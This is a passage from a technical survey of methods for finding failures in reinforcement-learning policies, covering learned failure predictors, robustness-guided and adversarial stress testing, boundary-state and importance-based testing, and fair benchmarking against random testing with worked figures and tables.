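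They tested policies for parking a car, making a humanoid walk, and driving around a track in the DonkeyCar simulator. Early in training, a policy acts almost at random and fails regardless of the scenario, so they discarded the first part of each log. They tried discarding between 5% and 80% and settled on 50% for parking, 10% for the humanoid and 30% for driving.

The remaining data still contain few failures, so a network could score well by predicting a pass every time. Indago therefore gives failures more weight in training. If 200 of 6,000 episodes are failures, each failure gets a weight of 15 and each pass about 0.52, so the two groups count equally.

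Even so, the networks were not very accurate. In parking, only 24% of the predicted failures were failures in the log, and the network caught only 17% of the logged failures. The figures were 62% and 48% for the humanoid, and 25% and 12% for driving. Biagiola and Tonella argue that a search can still work with these networks, because it only needs their scores to guide it in a useful direction.

Indago can search with a hill climber or a genetic algorithm. The hill climber makes several mutants of a scenario, scores them with the network, moves to the one with the highest score, and repeats until time runs out. The genetic algorithm does the same with a population of scenarios and also swaps parts between them. Neither runs the simulator during the search.

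Mutations can be random or follow saliency, which measures how strongly each input affects the network's output. Indago calculates the slope of f(x) for each number in the scenario, then changes the number with the steepest slope in the direction that raises f(x). For example, if the car's initial heading has the steepest slope, the search changes that heading and leaves the other vehicles where they are.

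The search can start from random scenarios or from scenarios in the training log where the agent failed. The final policy may pass those old scenarios but handle them badly, so a small change to one can make it fail again. Biagiola and Tonella give the example of a car that learns to reach a certain parking space but still fails if it starts facing the opposite way.

Each method proposed 100 scenarios in each of ten repetitions of the experiment. In the two simulators with random events, every scenario ran ten times and counted as a failure if the policy failed in more than half of the runs. Indago found 50% more failures than the sampling method of Uesato and colleagues. Its failing scenarios were about 78% more diverse, and the behaviour in them was 74% more diverse. Both methods used the predictor's scores, so the gain comes from Indago's step-by-step search or from starting that search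 at known failures. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) extends Indago by making scenario diversity a second goal of the search.

### DreamTest: predicting the episode first

Indago's network predicts whether the policy will fail directly from the road layout, without any information about what happens during the episode. *DreamTest*, by Xu and colleagues, uses a world model, a neural network that predicts how an episode will unfold. The model learns from every observation, action and reward in the training log, and also learns to imitate the policy's actions. Given a new scenario, it generates several imagined episodes without running the simulator or the policy.

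At each imagined step, the model estimates the probability that the episode ends there and the probability that ending there would be a failure. The episode's score is the sum of these failure probabilities, each weighted by the probability that the episode ends at that step. Suppose an episode ends at step 1 with probability 0.1, at step 2 with probability 0.5 and at step 3 with probability 0.4, and the failure probabilities are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5. The score is 0.02 + 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.62. DreamTest averages these scores over all the imagined episodes for a scenario.

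Xu and colleagues compared it with five older predictors that use only the scenario. Their measure is the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises how well a predictor ranks failures above passes without a fixed cut-off. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random ranking scores the failure rate. The table uses outcomes from the final policy:

| Task | Random ranking | Indago's network | Best older predictor | DreamTest |
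|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 0.014 | 0.061 | 0.061 | 0.120 |
| Humanoid | 0.066 | 0.149 | 0.177 | 0.198 |
| DonkeyCar | 0.128 | 0.235 | 0.304 | 0.422 |

DreamTest leads by 97%, 12% and 39% respectively, although the humanoid difference could be due to chance. When Xu and colleagues kept the trained model but removed the imagined episodes, the score on the log's own labels fell from 0.393 to 0.177 for DonkeyCar but hardly changed for the humanoid. They suggest that the humanoid's starting posture largely determines whether it falls, whereas whether a car fails depends on how it takes successive bends.

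They then gave each method 50 simulator runs and counted novel failures, those that don't match any failed scenario already in the log. Each predictor here is an ensemble that averages ten separately trained models, and each figure is for the search algorithm that worked best.

| Task | DreamTest | Best older predictor | Best of random testing and MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 14.5 | 11.2 | 0.7 |
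| Humanoid | 21.5 | 17.6 | 4.0 |
| DonkeyCar | 12.2 | 6.8 | 0.7 |

The advantage over the older predictors is significant in parking and DonkeyCar but not on the humanoid. The last column is weaker evidence against using the return to guide the search, because MDPFuzz has hardly any time to search in 50 runs, while the predictors had already learned from thousands of training episodes.

The DonkeyCar figure for random testing is also surprisingly low. At the logged roads' failure rate of 12.8%, 50 random runs should produce about six failures. The logged roads were presumably harder than the roads used in random testing.

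### Stale labels and rediscovered failures

Xu and colleagues identify two faults in earlier evaluations of failure predictors. The first is that the labels in a training log can be out of date. A scenario counts as a failure if the policy failed when it met that scenario in training, even if the finished policy would pass. They re-ran the logged scenarios with the finished policy and compared the outcomes. The number of logged failures is calculated from the failure rates they report:

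| Task | Labels that changed | Failures that became passes | Passes that became failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 2.0% | 71 of about 118 | 20 |
| Humanoid | 7.9% | 439 of about 746 | 406 |
| DonkeyCar | 10.0% | 227 of about 594 | 291 |

The overall percentages are small because most episodes are passes and stay passes. But about 60% of the recorded failures in parking and on the humanoid, and 38% of those in DonkeyCar, no longer occurred. Learning does not explain all of this change, because the humanoid and DonkeyCar simulators involve chance, which may also explain many of the passes that turned into failures.

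An evaluation that uses the old labels gives a predictor credit for identifying failures that the policy now avoids. In this case, using new labels didn't change which predictor ranked first, but it lowered DreamTest's score in parking from 0.156 to 0.120.

The second fault is that a search starting from known failures can find them again. With DreamTest and a genetic algorithm, the 50 DonkeyCar runs produced 36.8 failures on average, but 33.0 of these were exact copies of failures in the log. The 3.8 new failures covered about one type of behaviour. Scoring 3,000 random roads and running the best 50 produced 12.2 new failures of nearly five types. The genetic algorithm would have looked about three times as good if judged by total failures.

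Xu and colleagues suggest that DreamTest's accuracy made this worse. DreamTest may have located the dangerous region around a known failure so precisely that the search stayed there, while searches using less accurate predictors drifted away. Indago's 50% gain may also include some rediscovered failures, because several of its versions start from the log.

Removing exact copies is only a partial solution. Xu and colleagues treat two scenarios as the same if all their numbers agree to four decimal places, so moving a parked car by a millimetre can make a failure count as new. The tester should also group failures by behaviour, as Xu and colleagues do.

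### What a predictor needs that the return does not

A search guided by the return needs only the rewards from its own test runs. The predictors need more:

| Method | What the tester needs |
|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | Scenarios and outcomes from training, with the stage of training |
| STARLA | Labelled episodes and the policy's value estimates |
| Indago | Scenarios and outcomes from training |
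| DreamTest | Every observation, action and reward from training |

A team that trains its own policy can record all of this with little extra effort if it decides to before training begins. An outside tester may receive only the finished policy. STARLA can learn from that policy's test episodes, but they must include enough failures. In Cart Pole, its predictions became less accurate with fewer than 670 episodes, even though about a third of random episodes failed.

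The log may also contain too few failures. Biagiola and Tonella made the training scenarios easier and removed the early episodes, which left only 17 failures in the parking log and 13 in the driving log. They trained the network to predict a continuous measure of how close each episode came to failing, so that it could also learn from episodes that passed.

DreamTest also needs time to train. One model for the humanoid takes about 20 minutes, so an ensemble of ten takes 200 minutes. At 0.3 seconds per test, the speed given earlier for a simulated humanoid, random testing could run 40,000 episodes in that time and find about 2,600 failures at a failure rate of 6.6%. If each run took 18 seconds, random testing would find only about 44 failures in the same time. DreamTest, which finds 21.5 failures per 50 runs, would then match random testing's total after roughly four hours, including training.

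A predictor also goes out of date when the policy changes. If a team retrains the policy on the failures it has found, the old predictor will keep selecting scenarios that the new policy can handle. Re-running the recorded failures with the new policy first removes many of the stale labels. Parking had 132 failures in its log, and re-running them would take about 40 minutes even at 18 seconds each. This doesn't reveal scenarios that the old policy passed but the new one fails, so the tester should also run some random scenarios with the new policy and add the results before training the predictor again.

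## Steer by distance to failure, task difficulty or decision importance

A failure predictor has to be trained on failures, and a tester with a good policy and no training log may not have any. Without labelled failures, the tester can still measure how close an episode came to breaking a safety rule, judge from the task which scenarios are hardest, or find the moments in an episode when a wrong action would do the most harm.

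### Measure how close an episode came to failure

Suppose a car must stay at least 2 metres away from other vehicles. The robustness value of an episode is its smallest gap in metres minus 2. A negative value means the car broke the rule, and a small positive value means it nearly broke it.

In two invented episodes, the car overtakes a lorry and earns a return of 150, with the same arrival time in both. In the first, the smallest gap is 9 metres, so the robustness value is 7. In the second, the car cuts in 2.3 metres ahead of the lorry, so the value is 0.3. A search guided by the return would rank the episodes equally, whereas one guided by robustness would mutate the second.

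The same idea works in Cart Pole, where every pass earns a reward of 500. The pole must stay within 12 degrees of upright, so the robustness value is 12 minus its largest lean in degrees. The value is 9 for a pass with a largest lean of 3 degrees and 0.5 for one with a largest lean of 11.5 degrees.

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, explain how to write more complicated rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. In one of their examples, two aircraft must always be at least 500 feet apart horizontally or at least 100 feet apart vertically. Either separation is enough, so the value at each moment is the larger of the two margins, where a margin is the actual separation minus the required minimum. The value for the whole flight is the smallest of these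 values. If the aircraft are 300 feet apart horizontally and 130 feet apart vertically, the margins are −200 and 30, so the value is 30. If the vertical separation falls to 80 feet, the margins are −200 and −20, so the value is −20, and a negative value means the aircraft have violated the rule.

Units can distort the result. Cart Pole also requires the cart to stay within 2.4 units of the centre, and the robustness for both rules together is the smaller of the two margins. Suppose the pole is 1 degree from its limit and the cart is 0.9 units from the edge. The cart's margin is the smaller number, although the cart has over a third of its room left and the pole has only a twelfth. Dividing each margin by its limit solves the problem here. Corso and colleagues point out that a variable's range may not be known in advance, and that robustness can be hard to minimise because it doesn't always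 change smoothly.

A low robustness value doesn't guarantee that a failure is nearby. For example, a car that parks in narrow bays will have small gaps in every successful episode. The tester can check whether low values indicate nearby failures by using the pilot described earlier and grouping the passes by robustness instead of return. The tester also needs a written rule for each kind of failure, since a rule about gaps between vehicles won't detect that a car is about to leave the road. Robustness also requires access to the distances and angles in the simulator.

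### Train an adversary to find likely failures

Falsification is the search for disturbances that make a system break a stated rule. The tester can minimise the robustness value with general optimisation methods, or use it in place of the return in a mutation search. The disturbances often include events during the episode, such as gusts of wind, sensor errors or the movements of other drivers, so the tester can influence the whole episode and not just its start.

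With that much control, failures are easy to produce but may mean little. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the tested car's lane at the last moment. No driver could avoid the collision, so testers learn nothing about the policy from it. The method therefore searches for the most likely path to a failure.

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to train an adversary while the tested system stays fixed. At each step, the adversary chooses a disturbance, the simulator applies it, and the tested system responds. The adversary's reward depends on how likely the disturbances are and whether they lead to a failure, not on the reward used to train the tested policy. In the standard form described in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020), the adversary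 usually gets 0 for reaching a failure. If the run ends without one, it gets minus the miss distance, which is how far the system was from failing.

The likelihood part is usually the logarithm of each disturbance's probability. Adding the logarithms gives the logarithm of the probability of the whole path, so less likely paths score lower. The following example uses invented numbers:

| Path | Probability of each disturbance | Sum of logarithms | Result | Total reward |
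|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 | −4.6 | Collision | −4.6 |
| B | 0.5, 0.5, 0.001 | −8.3 | Collision | −8.3 |
| C | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | −2.1 | Misses by 6 metres | −8.1 |

The reward favors A, the more likely collision, but it also favors the harmless path C over the collision in B. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) includes in the reward a constant penalty for paths without a failure, which corrects this. A penalty of 100 lowers C's total to −108.1.

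Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, while the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it. They searched for the most likely near mid-air collisions in encounters involving two or three aircraft, and reported the results to the development team. They also ran the new system and its predecessor, TCAS, side by side to find cases where only the new one failed. A tester could use the same comparison after retraining a policy, to look for failures that the old policy avoided.

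The method doesn't need access to the tested system's internals. One version doesn't need the simulator's state either, because the adversary chooses the random seeds that produce the disturbances. But the tester needs to control the simulator at every step and to have a model, based on data or expert knowledge, of how likely each disturbance is. If the model gives sudden braking by other drivers too low a probability, the adversary will avoid crashes that happen on real roads.

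Searching for the most likely failure also narrows the range of failures a tester finds. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) criticises falsification methods for tending to converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or the most severe. A tester who wants to find several kinds of failure has to add a reward for novelty or exclude failures already found.

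### A learned adversary compared with sampling

A trained adversary doesn't necessarily find more failures than a simpler search. In *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios*, Chang, Vargas and colleagues (2026) trained an adversary to drive in front of other cars and make them crash while staying safe itself. It used laser distance sensors and controlled its own steering and acceleration. The tested cars used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from the car ahead, and a rule for changing lanes, so the experiment compares search methods without testing a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

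Chang and colleagues compared this adversary with cross-entropy sampling, the rare-event method mentioned earlier, on a platoon (a line of cars in a single lane) and on a highway with several lanes. The counts are averages over four repetitions of 1,000 samples. The last column is calculated from the two before it, assuming one simulation per sample.

| Scenario | Method | Failures found | Seconds per simulation | Failures per hour |
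|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platoon | Cross-entropy | 527.8 | 3.6 | 528 |
| Platoon | Learned adversary | 103.8 | 7.3 | 51 |
| Several lanes | Cross-entropy | 117.8 | 2.2 | 193 |
| Several lanes | Learned adversary | 154.8 | 7.2 | 77 |

The learned adversary found 31% more failures per sample than cross-entropy sampling on the multi-lane highway, but its simulations took more than three times as long. Cross-entropy sampling found more failures per hour in both scenarios. Chang and colleagues suggest that its large lead in the platoon may be partly due to its template for the attacking car's behaviour. The learned adversary doesn't need a template, so it is more useful when the tester can't describe the dangerous manoeuvre in advance.

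Chang and colleagues also scored the severity of the failures from the speed of the crash, the braking and the distance between the cars. The learned adversary's failures scored higher on the highway (0.40 compared with 0.23) but lower in the platoon (0.11 compared with 0.17). Chang and colleagues also conclude that its failures were more realistic, because it drove more like a normal driver. The evidence for this is weak, since the differences are smaller than the variation between the four repetitions.

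The study also gives little evidence on how well distance to failure guides a search. Chang and colleagues define robustness from the attacker's side, so a positive value means the attack succeeded. The learned adversary's reward uses only the sign of this value at the end of the episode. Before that, the adversary earns reward for moving forward and driving fast, so an attack that nearly succeeds earns no more than one that fails by a wide margin.

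### Start with the scenarios that look hardest

A tester who can't measure distance to failure may still know which scenarios are difficult. A pole that starts with a large tilt is harder to balance than an upright one, whatever policy controls the cart. Lin and colleagues built Prior Random Testing on this idea. It spreads scenarios evenly over the permitted range but starts where the task looks hardest.

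In one dimension, the method picks the point farthest from its nearest existing test. Suppose a scenario is a single number between 0 and 1, and the tester has already tried 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The method tries 1 next, because it is 0.3 away from the nearest test. It then tries 0.5, which is 0.2 away from both 0.3 and 0.7, followed by 0.85, which is 0.15 away from both 0.7 and 1.

This step favours the edges of the range, because a test at an edge has a neighbour on only one side, while a test in the middle of a gap is only half the gap's width from its neighbours. In Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and the humanoid task, the hardest scenarios are at the edges because the tilts, pushes and changes of posture are largest there.

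In Mountain Car, Lin and colleagues judged the hardest start to be near the bottom of the valley with no speed, which is in the middle of the range. They therefore convert each number before running the test, so that the search starts in the middle but still spreads out evenly. On a scale from 0 to 1, they subtract numbers up to 0.5 from 0.5 and larger numbers from 1.5. The three new tests at 1, 0.5 and 0.85 become 0.5, 0 and 0.65.

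The method also adds some randomness, and a setting called confidence determines how closely each new test follows the calculated point. At a confidence of 1, the test is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap. Lin and colleagues use 20, so about 89% of tests aimed at the midpoint of a gap fall within a tenth of the distance from there to either end.

With several dimensions, the method chooses a value for one dimension at a time. It starts with the dimension that has the largest gap relative to its range and picks a value in that gap. It then keeps only the existing tests closest to that value and repeats these steps for the remaining dimensions. For example, with 99 existing tests and two dimensions, it keeps about a tenth of the tests after choosing the first value. This approximates the emptiest region without searching for the farthest point in all dimensions at once, which is much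 harder.

Prior Random Testing doesn't use the return, the states or the outcomes of earlier tests, so the tester can generate all the tests before running any and split them between computers. It needed 58% to 87% fewer tests than random testing to find a first failure in the four tasks. Its scenarios were also more evenly spread, by an entropy measure, than those of any other method Lin and colleagues tried.

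This approach relies on the tester's guess, which may be wrong. In Mountain Car, the guess was position −0.5, but the failures lay near −0.3, so the first one took longer to find. Lin and colleagues also cite work by Eniser and others in which an agent passed a difficult task but failed an easier one. A driving policy trained mostly in heavy traffic might handle busy junctions well but run a stop sign on an empty road. A tester who assumes that more vehicles always make driving harder would test the busy junctions first and find that failure later.

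In a task with few dimensions, spacing the tests evenly limits the harm from a wrong guess. In two dimensions, a grid of 400 tests has points a twentieth of each range apart, so it will hit any square failing region wider than that. With the humanoid's 47 numbers, no feasible number of tests can fill the space, so the result depends much more on the guess.

The tester also has to check that the hardest scenarios are solvable. Lin and colleagues used other trained agents to confirm that every failing scenario in Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Mountain Car had a solution. Without this check, starting at the edges may produce many failures that no policy could have avoided.

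### Test the moments just before failure becomes unavoidable

The steering experiment by Pang and colleagues suggests that most decisions in a long episode hardly matter. A tester can save time by starting the policy at the points where a wrong action would lead to failure.

In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, Tappler, Córdoba and colleagues (2022) find such points by solving the task with a search that doesn't use the policy. They tested agents on the first level of Super Mario Bros., where a failure means losing a life. The search tries one action after another. When Mario dies, it goes back to an earlier state and tries a different action, and it stops at the end of the level. The same action can have different results, so the search may need to repeat it. It needs 22 repetitions for a 90% chance of seeing a result that occurs one time in ten.

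The successful path passes through boundary states, from which at least one action leads to a position where death is unavoidable. The last moment at which Mario can still jump over a pit would be one, for example. To test an agent there, the tester replays the path up to the boundary state and then lets the agent play. Tappler and colleagues gave each agent 40 steps to survive and ran each test ten times.

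The three tested agents could choose from different sets of actions. After 80,000 training episodes, the agent with only two actions, running and jumping to the right, failed about 10% of these tests, while the agent with the largest set failed about 38%. Further tests started the agent slightly before or after the boundary states and found failures near two states where the original tests had found none. The search took a few minutes on a laptop, whereas training had taken several days on a cluster.

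These percentages are not failure rates for normal play, because the search chose the path to each boundary state and the agent might never reach that state by itself. For instance, an agent that always jumps early would never stand at the edge of a pit. Before treating such a failure as urgent, the tester should check whether the policy's own episodes come close to the state where the test began.

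Tappler and colleagues also found that agents that earned more reward usually failed a smaller share of tests, with a correlation of −0.7 across agents at four stages of training. This supports using average reward to compare agents, but it doesn't establish that one agent's low-scoring scenarios lie near its failures. Among the agents with little training, however, the safest one earned the least. Training with sparser rewards for progress, so that the penalty for dying carried more weight, made the agents less safe in all but one comparison after 20,000 episodes.

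To use boundary states, the tester needs a task that a search can solve and a simulator that can return to earlier states or replay actions. The search also finds only the dangers along the path it takes. If a level has an upper and a lower route, a search that takes the upper one won't produce tests for pits on the lower one.

### Rank states by how much the action matters

With a complete model of the environment, the tester can calculate how much each decision matters. Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024), in *Test Where Decisions Matter*, define the importance of a state as

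importance(s) = highest e(s, a) − lowest e(s, a), over all actions a

Here e(s, a) is the chance of staying safe after taking action a in state s, if every later decision that is still open is made as safely as possible. Suppose an agent stands beside a pool of lava. Turning away leaves a 100% chance of staying safe, but stepping forward onto a slippery tile leaves only 40%, so the importance of that state is 0.6. In the middle of an empty room, every action leaves a 100% chance, so the importance is 0. It is also 0 when the agent is certain to slide into the lava whatever it does.

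The test then proceeds as follows:

1. Calculate two bounds on the chance of staying safe from each state. One assumes the safest action wherever the policy's choice is still unknown, and the other assumes the most dangerous action.
2. Rank the states by importance and look up the policy's action in the highest-ranked ones.
3. Remove the actions that the policy did not choose from the model and recalculate both bounds.
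4. Repeat until the bounds are close together everywhere or the test budget runs out.

If the policy makes an unsafe choice in one state, the states leading to it become more important in the next round, so the tests work backwards from a danger to the last point where the policy could have avoided it. If the lower bound for a state is high enough, this proves that the policy is safe from there, provided that the model is correct. A search for failures can't prove this, however many episodes end without a failure.

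Pranger and colleagues first tried the method in a small grid world that had lava in it and 196 states. They had to look up the policy's action only 33 times to classify 145 states as safe and the other 51 as unsafe. When they chose states at random instead of by importance, they had to look up the action in almost every state.

They also tested drone controllers in a model with 25,517 states and different levels of wind noise. At the two highest noise levels, they found 15 and 775 states in which the controller behaved unsafely although a safe choice existed. Calculating which states are unsafe whatever the controller does prevents those states from being counted as controller failures. At a noise level of 0.25, ranking the states reduced the total time from about 30 minutes to 4.5 minutes.

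The Atari game Skiing has about 2.2 million states, too many to test every important one. Pranger and colleagues grouped similar states and tested 20% of each group. If one test failed, they marked the whole group as unsafe. This cut the number of tests by up to a factor of five. But a group can pass while one of its untested states is unsafe, so passing the tests no longer proves that the policy is safe.

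The main obstacle is that the method needs a model listing every state and the probability of every transition. A tester can write such a model for a grid world, but not for CARLA, with its weather, traffic and camera images. The method as described also requires a policy that always takes the same action in the same state.

### Add noise where the car's behaviour is unusual

*ReMAV* (Sharif and Marijan, 2023), a tool for testing self-driving cars, needs no such model. It learns a signal from logs of what the car observes and does. The logs don't include the reward used to train the car, so ReMAV is useful when a supplier withholds that reward.

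The tool infers a substitute by inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain the observed behaviour. It trains a second driver to imitate the car and a network, called the discriminator, to distinguish the two. If D is the discriminator's estimated probability that an action came from the real car, the inferred reward is

inferred reward = log D − log(1 − D)

An action with D = 0.9 gets a reward of about 2.2, and one with D = 0.1 gets about −2.2. A low reward means the action is unusual for this car. Sharif and Marijan interpret it as a sign that the car is uncertain, though an unusual action can also be the right response to an unusual situation.

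ReMAV then measures the inferred reward in normal driving and sets a threshold two standard deviations below its mean. If the values follow a bell curve, about 2% of them fall below the threshold. During a test, whenever the inferred reward is below the threshold, ReMAV adds a small amount of noise to either the car's camera image or the actions of pedestrians and other drivers.

Sharif and Marijan tested a CARLA driver on a straight road, at a pedestrian crossing and at a three-way junction, with 50 episodes for each kind of noise. They compared ReMAV with adding the same kinds of noise at random moments or at every moment. The table gives the collision rates with pedestrians at the crossing and with other vehicles at the junction:

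| Test | Pedestrians, camera noise | Pedestrians, noise in their movements | Vehicles, camera noise | Vehicles, noise in their movements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random moments | 6% | 13% | 13% | 11% |
| Every moment | 7% | 20% | 15% | 0% |
| ReMAV | 33% | 49% | 32% | 35% |

Without noise, the rates were about 1% for pedestrians and 5% for vehicles. On the straight road, ReMAV caused no collisions, but the car sometimes left the road.

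Surprisingly, constant noise caused far fewer collisions than ReMAV, even though it also disturbs the car whenever the inferred reward is low. Constant noise may have changed the car's route so that it never reached the difficult situations, but the experiment doesn't establish this. To check, a tester could record how often the inferred reward falls below the threshold in each test, and repeat the comparison with the same scenarios and random seeds.

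ReMAV needs less information than most of these methods, but Sharif and Marijan still spent four hours collecting logs and trained the imitating driver for up to 500 simulated episodes. The failures also depend on noise added during the episode. A collision after a slight change in a pedestrian's movement could happen on a real road, but one caused by camera noise matters only if a real camera could produce similar errors. The tester should therefore replay each failure without the noise and report separately the ones that still occur.

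## Compare the guided search with random testing

Unlike random testing, a guided search may need a pool of seeds or a trained network before it can start, and it usually takes extra time to choose each test. To find out whether this extra work is worthwhile, a tester has to give random testing the same resources and compare the results. Kang and colleagues point out that earlier studies of new tools often left out this comparison.

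### Rules for a fair comparison

The tester should choose the measure before the first run, because different measures can favour different methods. Suppose each method runs 10,000 tests. The search finds its first failure on test 3,000 and ends with 60 failures of two kinds, while random testing finds its first on test 900 and ends with 10 failures of five kinds. The search found more failures, but random testing found one sooner and found more kinds. If a single failure would block a release, the number of tests to the first failure matters most. A team that wants examples for retraining may care more about the total, and engineers fixing the causes need failures of different kinds.

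Counting failures also requires a rule for duplicates. Kang and colleagues count two failures as different if either the start or the sequence of states differs. This rule favours any method that makes small changes to old scenarios, because a tiny change is enough for the same collision to count again. If a search starts from known failures, the tester should leave exact copies of them out of the total.

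Guided search and random testing are best compared twice, once with the same number of tests and once with the same number of hours. Lin and colleagues report both comparisons because time usually matters most in a simulator, but the number of runs matters more when each run is expensive.

Preparation belongs in the budget. Suppose a search uses m runs to prepare and then finds k times as many failures per run as random testing. If the tester ignores any failures during preparation, the search overtakes random testing only after this many runs:

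m × k / (k − 1)

With 1,000 seeds at two runs each, m is 2,000. A search that finds failures 1.5 times as often as random testing then needs 6,000 runs in total to catch up, and one that finds them 1.1 times as often needs 22,000. If the tester also applies the failure oracle to the preparation runs, most of this disadvantage disappears, because those runs are close to random tests.

Both methods also need the same policy, oracle, validity check and range of scenarios. If mutation can push a scenario outside the range that random testing samples, the search may find failures that random testing could never reach.

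Each method needs several repetitions, and a guided search may need more than random testing because one early discovery can change the rest of the search. In Kang and colleagues' benchmark, the number of failures MDPFuzz found in CARLA had a standard deviation of 55% of the mean. With five repetitions, the standard error is about 25% of the mean. Reducing that to 10% would take about 30 repetitions, or 15 days on one machine at 12 hours each.

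If some repetitions end without a failure, the tester can't calculate the average number of tests needed to find the first failure. Lin and colleagues could give only a lower bound on this average, 96,192 tests, for G-Model in Mountain Car. The tester can instead report the median, or the share of repetitions that found a failure within the budget.

### The replication of MDPFuzz

To check MDPFuzz, Mazouni and colleagues first ran the original code, with and without repairs, and then rewrote the tool from its published description.

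The Coop Navi code had a second bug. The code perturbed each seed but then reran the unperturbed seed, so fixing only the first bug would have made every sensitivity zero.

Mazouni and colleagues also found a problem with the original comparison, in which Pang and colleagues tested MDPFuzz against a version that keeps a mutant only if it lowers the return. The released code contained this return-only version for BipedalWalker alone, and it still computed the novelty scores without using them. Skipping that computation is the return-only version's main advantage. Mazouni and colleagues suspect that the unused computation also slowed the return-only version in the published comparison, but they couldn't confirm it.

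In the first stage, both versions had the original time budget of 12 hours, or 24 in CARLA. With the bugs fixed, the return-only version found more failures in three of the four tasks, and the full method found more in CARLA. In those three tasks, the return-only version took less than six hours to run as many tests as the full method ran in 12. In CARLA, it took 16 hours to run as many as the full method ran in 24.

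In the second stage, Mazouni and colleagues ran the two searches and random testing on seven tasks: ACAS Xu, BipedalWalker, CARLA, Coop Navi, Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Taxi. Each method had 5,000 tests, and the two searches used 1,000 of theirs to fill the seed pool. The team ran each method five times on each task, except in CARLA, where they ran it three times.

The return-only version found at least as many failures as the full method in every task. It found 175% more in ACAS Xu and 33% more in CARLA, so the novelty test no longer had an advantage in CARLA after the rewrite. Both searches found more failures than random testing in six tasks and about the same number in Lunar Lander.

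The equal budgets may still favour the searches. Each seed and each mutant that joins the pool needs a second run to estimate its sensitivity. Mazouni and colleagues don't state whether these runs count towards the 5,000. If the second runs don't count, those for the 1,000 seeds alone mean that each search had 20% more runs than random testing.

The searches may have tied with random testing in Lunar Lander because low returns did not lead them to the clusters of failures. The comparison was also not very precise. At a failure rate of about 0.5%, 5,000 random tests produce about 25 failures, and that number typically varies by about five between repetitions. With five repetitions, a difference of less than about a quarter in the number of failures found could go unnoticed, so the tie rules out only a large advantage for the searches.

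Mazouni and colleagues also plotted the failures on two-dimensional maps that place similar scenarios close together. In CARLA and Coop Navi, the failures from random testing were spread widely, while the searches concentrated on particular clusters. Reducing CARLA's 406 numbers to two dimensions loses much of the detail, but a later benchmark found a similar pattern using another method.

### The 2026 benchmark

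Kang and colleagues compared random testing with five tools in Mountain Car, BipedalWalker and CARLA. Every method had 12 hours and five repetitions on the same hardware. The policies failed in 1.1% of 1,000 random scenarios in Mountain Car, 1.6% in BipedalWalker and 7.2% in CARLA.

To exclude impossible scenarios, a failure counted only if a second, independently trained policy succeeded from the same start. The second policies failed in 0%, 0% and 2.5% of random scenarios. This check can also remove genuine failures, because a scenario may be solvable even if both policies fail. A search that finds especially hard scenarios would lose more of its failures this way than random testing would.

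Each cell gives the average number of failures, the average number of tests and the failures per test:

| Method | Mountain Car | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 of 626,885 (0.91%) | 8,026 of 444,764 (1.81%) | 157 of 2,377 (6.61%) |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 of 446,376 (1.31%) | 11,945 of 359,301 (3.32%) | 291 of 1,909 (15.19%) |
| Quality-diversity search | 5,455 of 453,012 (1.20%) | 7,330 of 131,919 (5.56%) | 195 of 2,175 (9.02%) |
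| G-Model | 1,210 of 247,001 (0.49%) | 1,050 of 100,906 (1.04%) | 188 of 2,380 (7.92%) |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 of 86,480 (1.21%) | 1,000 of 87,379 (1.14%) | 140 of 2,217 (6.33%) |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 of 86,868 (1.21%) | 97 of 7,413 (1.32%) | 77 of 2,067 (3.81%) |

MDPFuzz found the most failures in all three tasks. Kang and colleagues attribute this mainly to speed, since a lightweight tool can run more tests in 12 hours. They used an updated version of MDPFuzz because of the replication study, but don't specify whether it still has the novelty test.

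MDPFuzz may have beaten SeqDivFuzz because it was faster, but speed can't explain why it beat random testing, which ran more tests in every task. In BipedalWalker, MDPFuzz's 359,301 tests produced 11,945 failures, compared with the roughly 6,480 expected at random testing's failure rate. MDPFuzz must therefore have chosen scenarios that were more likely to fail.

The runs that estimate sensitivity could again distort the figures. If the table leaves them out, MDPFuzz used the simulator more than its number of tests suggests. On the cautious assumption that it ran the simulator as often as random testing did, its failures per run would be 0.93% in Mountain Car, 2.69% in BipedalWalker and 12.2% in CARLA. Its lead over random testing would nearly disappear in Mountain Car but remain large in the other two.

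### How certain the lead is

The five repetitions support MDPFuzz's lead much better in BipedalWalker than in the other two tasks. The table below is calculated from the spread that Kang and colleagues report:

| Task | Extra failures over random testing | Lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 2% | 1.5 |
| BipedalWalker | 49% | 8 |
| CARLA | 85% | 1.9 |

In CARLA, the number of failures MDPFuzz found varied by 55% between repetitions, compared with 4.5% for random testing. The number of tests it completed also varied, by 33%. Its lead over random testing in failures per test is clearer, at about three standard errors, but comes from only five runs.

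Kang and colleagues report that MDPFuzz found significantly more failures than every other method. They give one ranking for all three tasks, which doesn't show that MDPFuzz led in each one. They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares paired results by the direction and size of their differences. With only the five pairs from CARLA, the two-sided version can't give a p-value below 0.0625, so a difference in CARLA alone couldn't be significant.

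In BipedalWalker, which method finds the most failures depends on whether each gets the same number of tests or the same number of hours. The quality-diversity search found 5.56 failures per 100 tests, compared with 3.32 for MDPFuzz, but it ran so few tests in the same time that it found fewer failures than even random testing. If each run took 18 seconds, as in CARLA, the search's extra computation would add little to the total time, and it might find the most failures.

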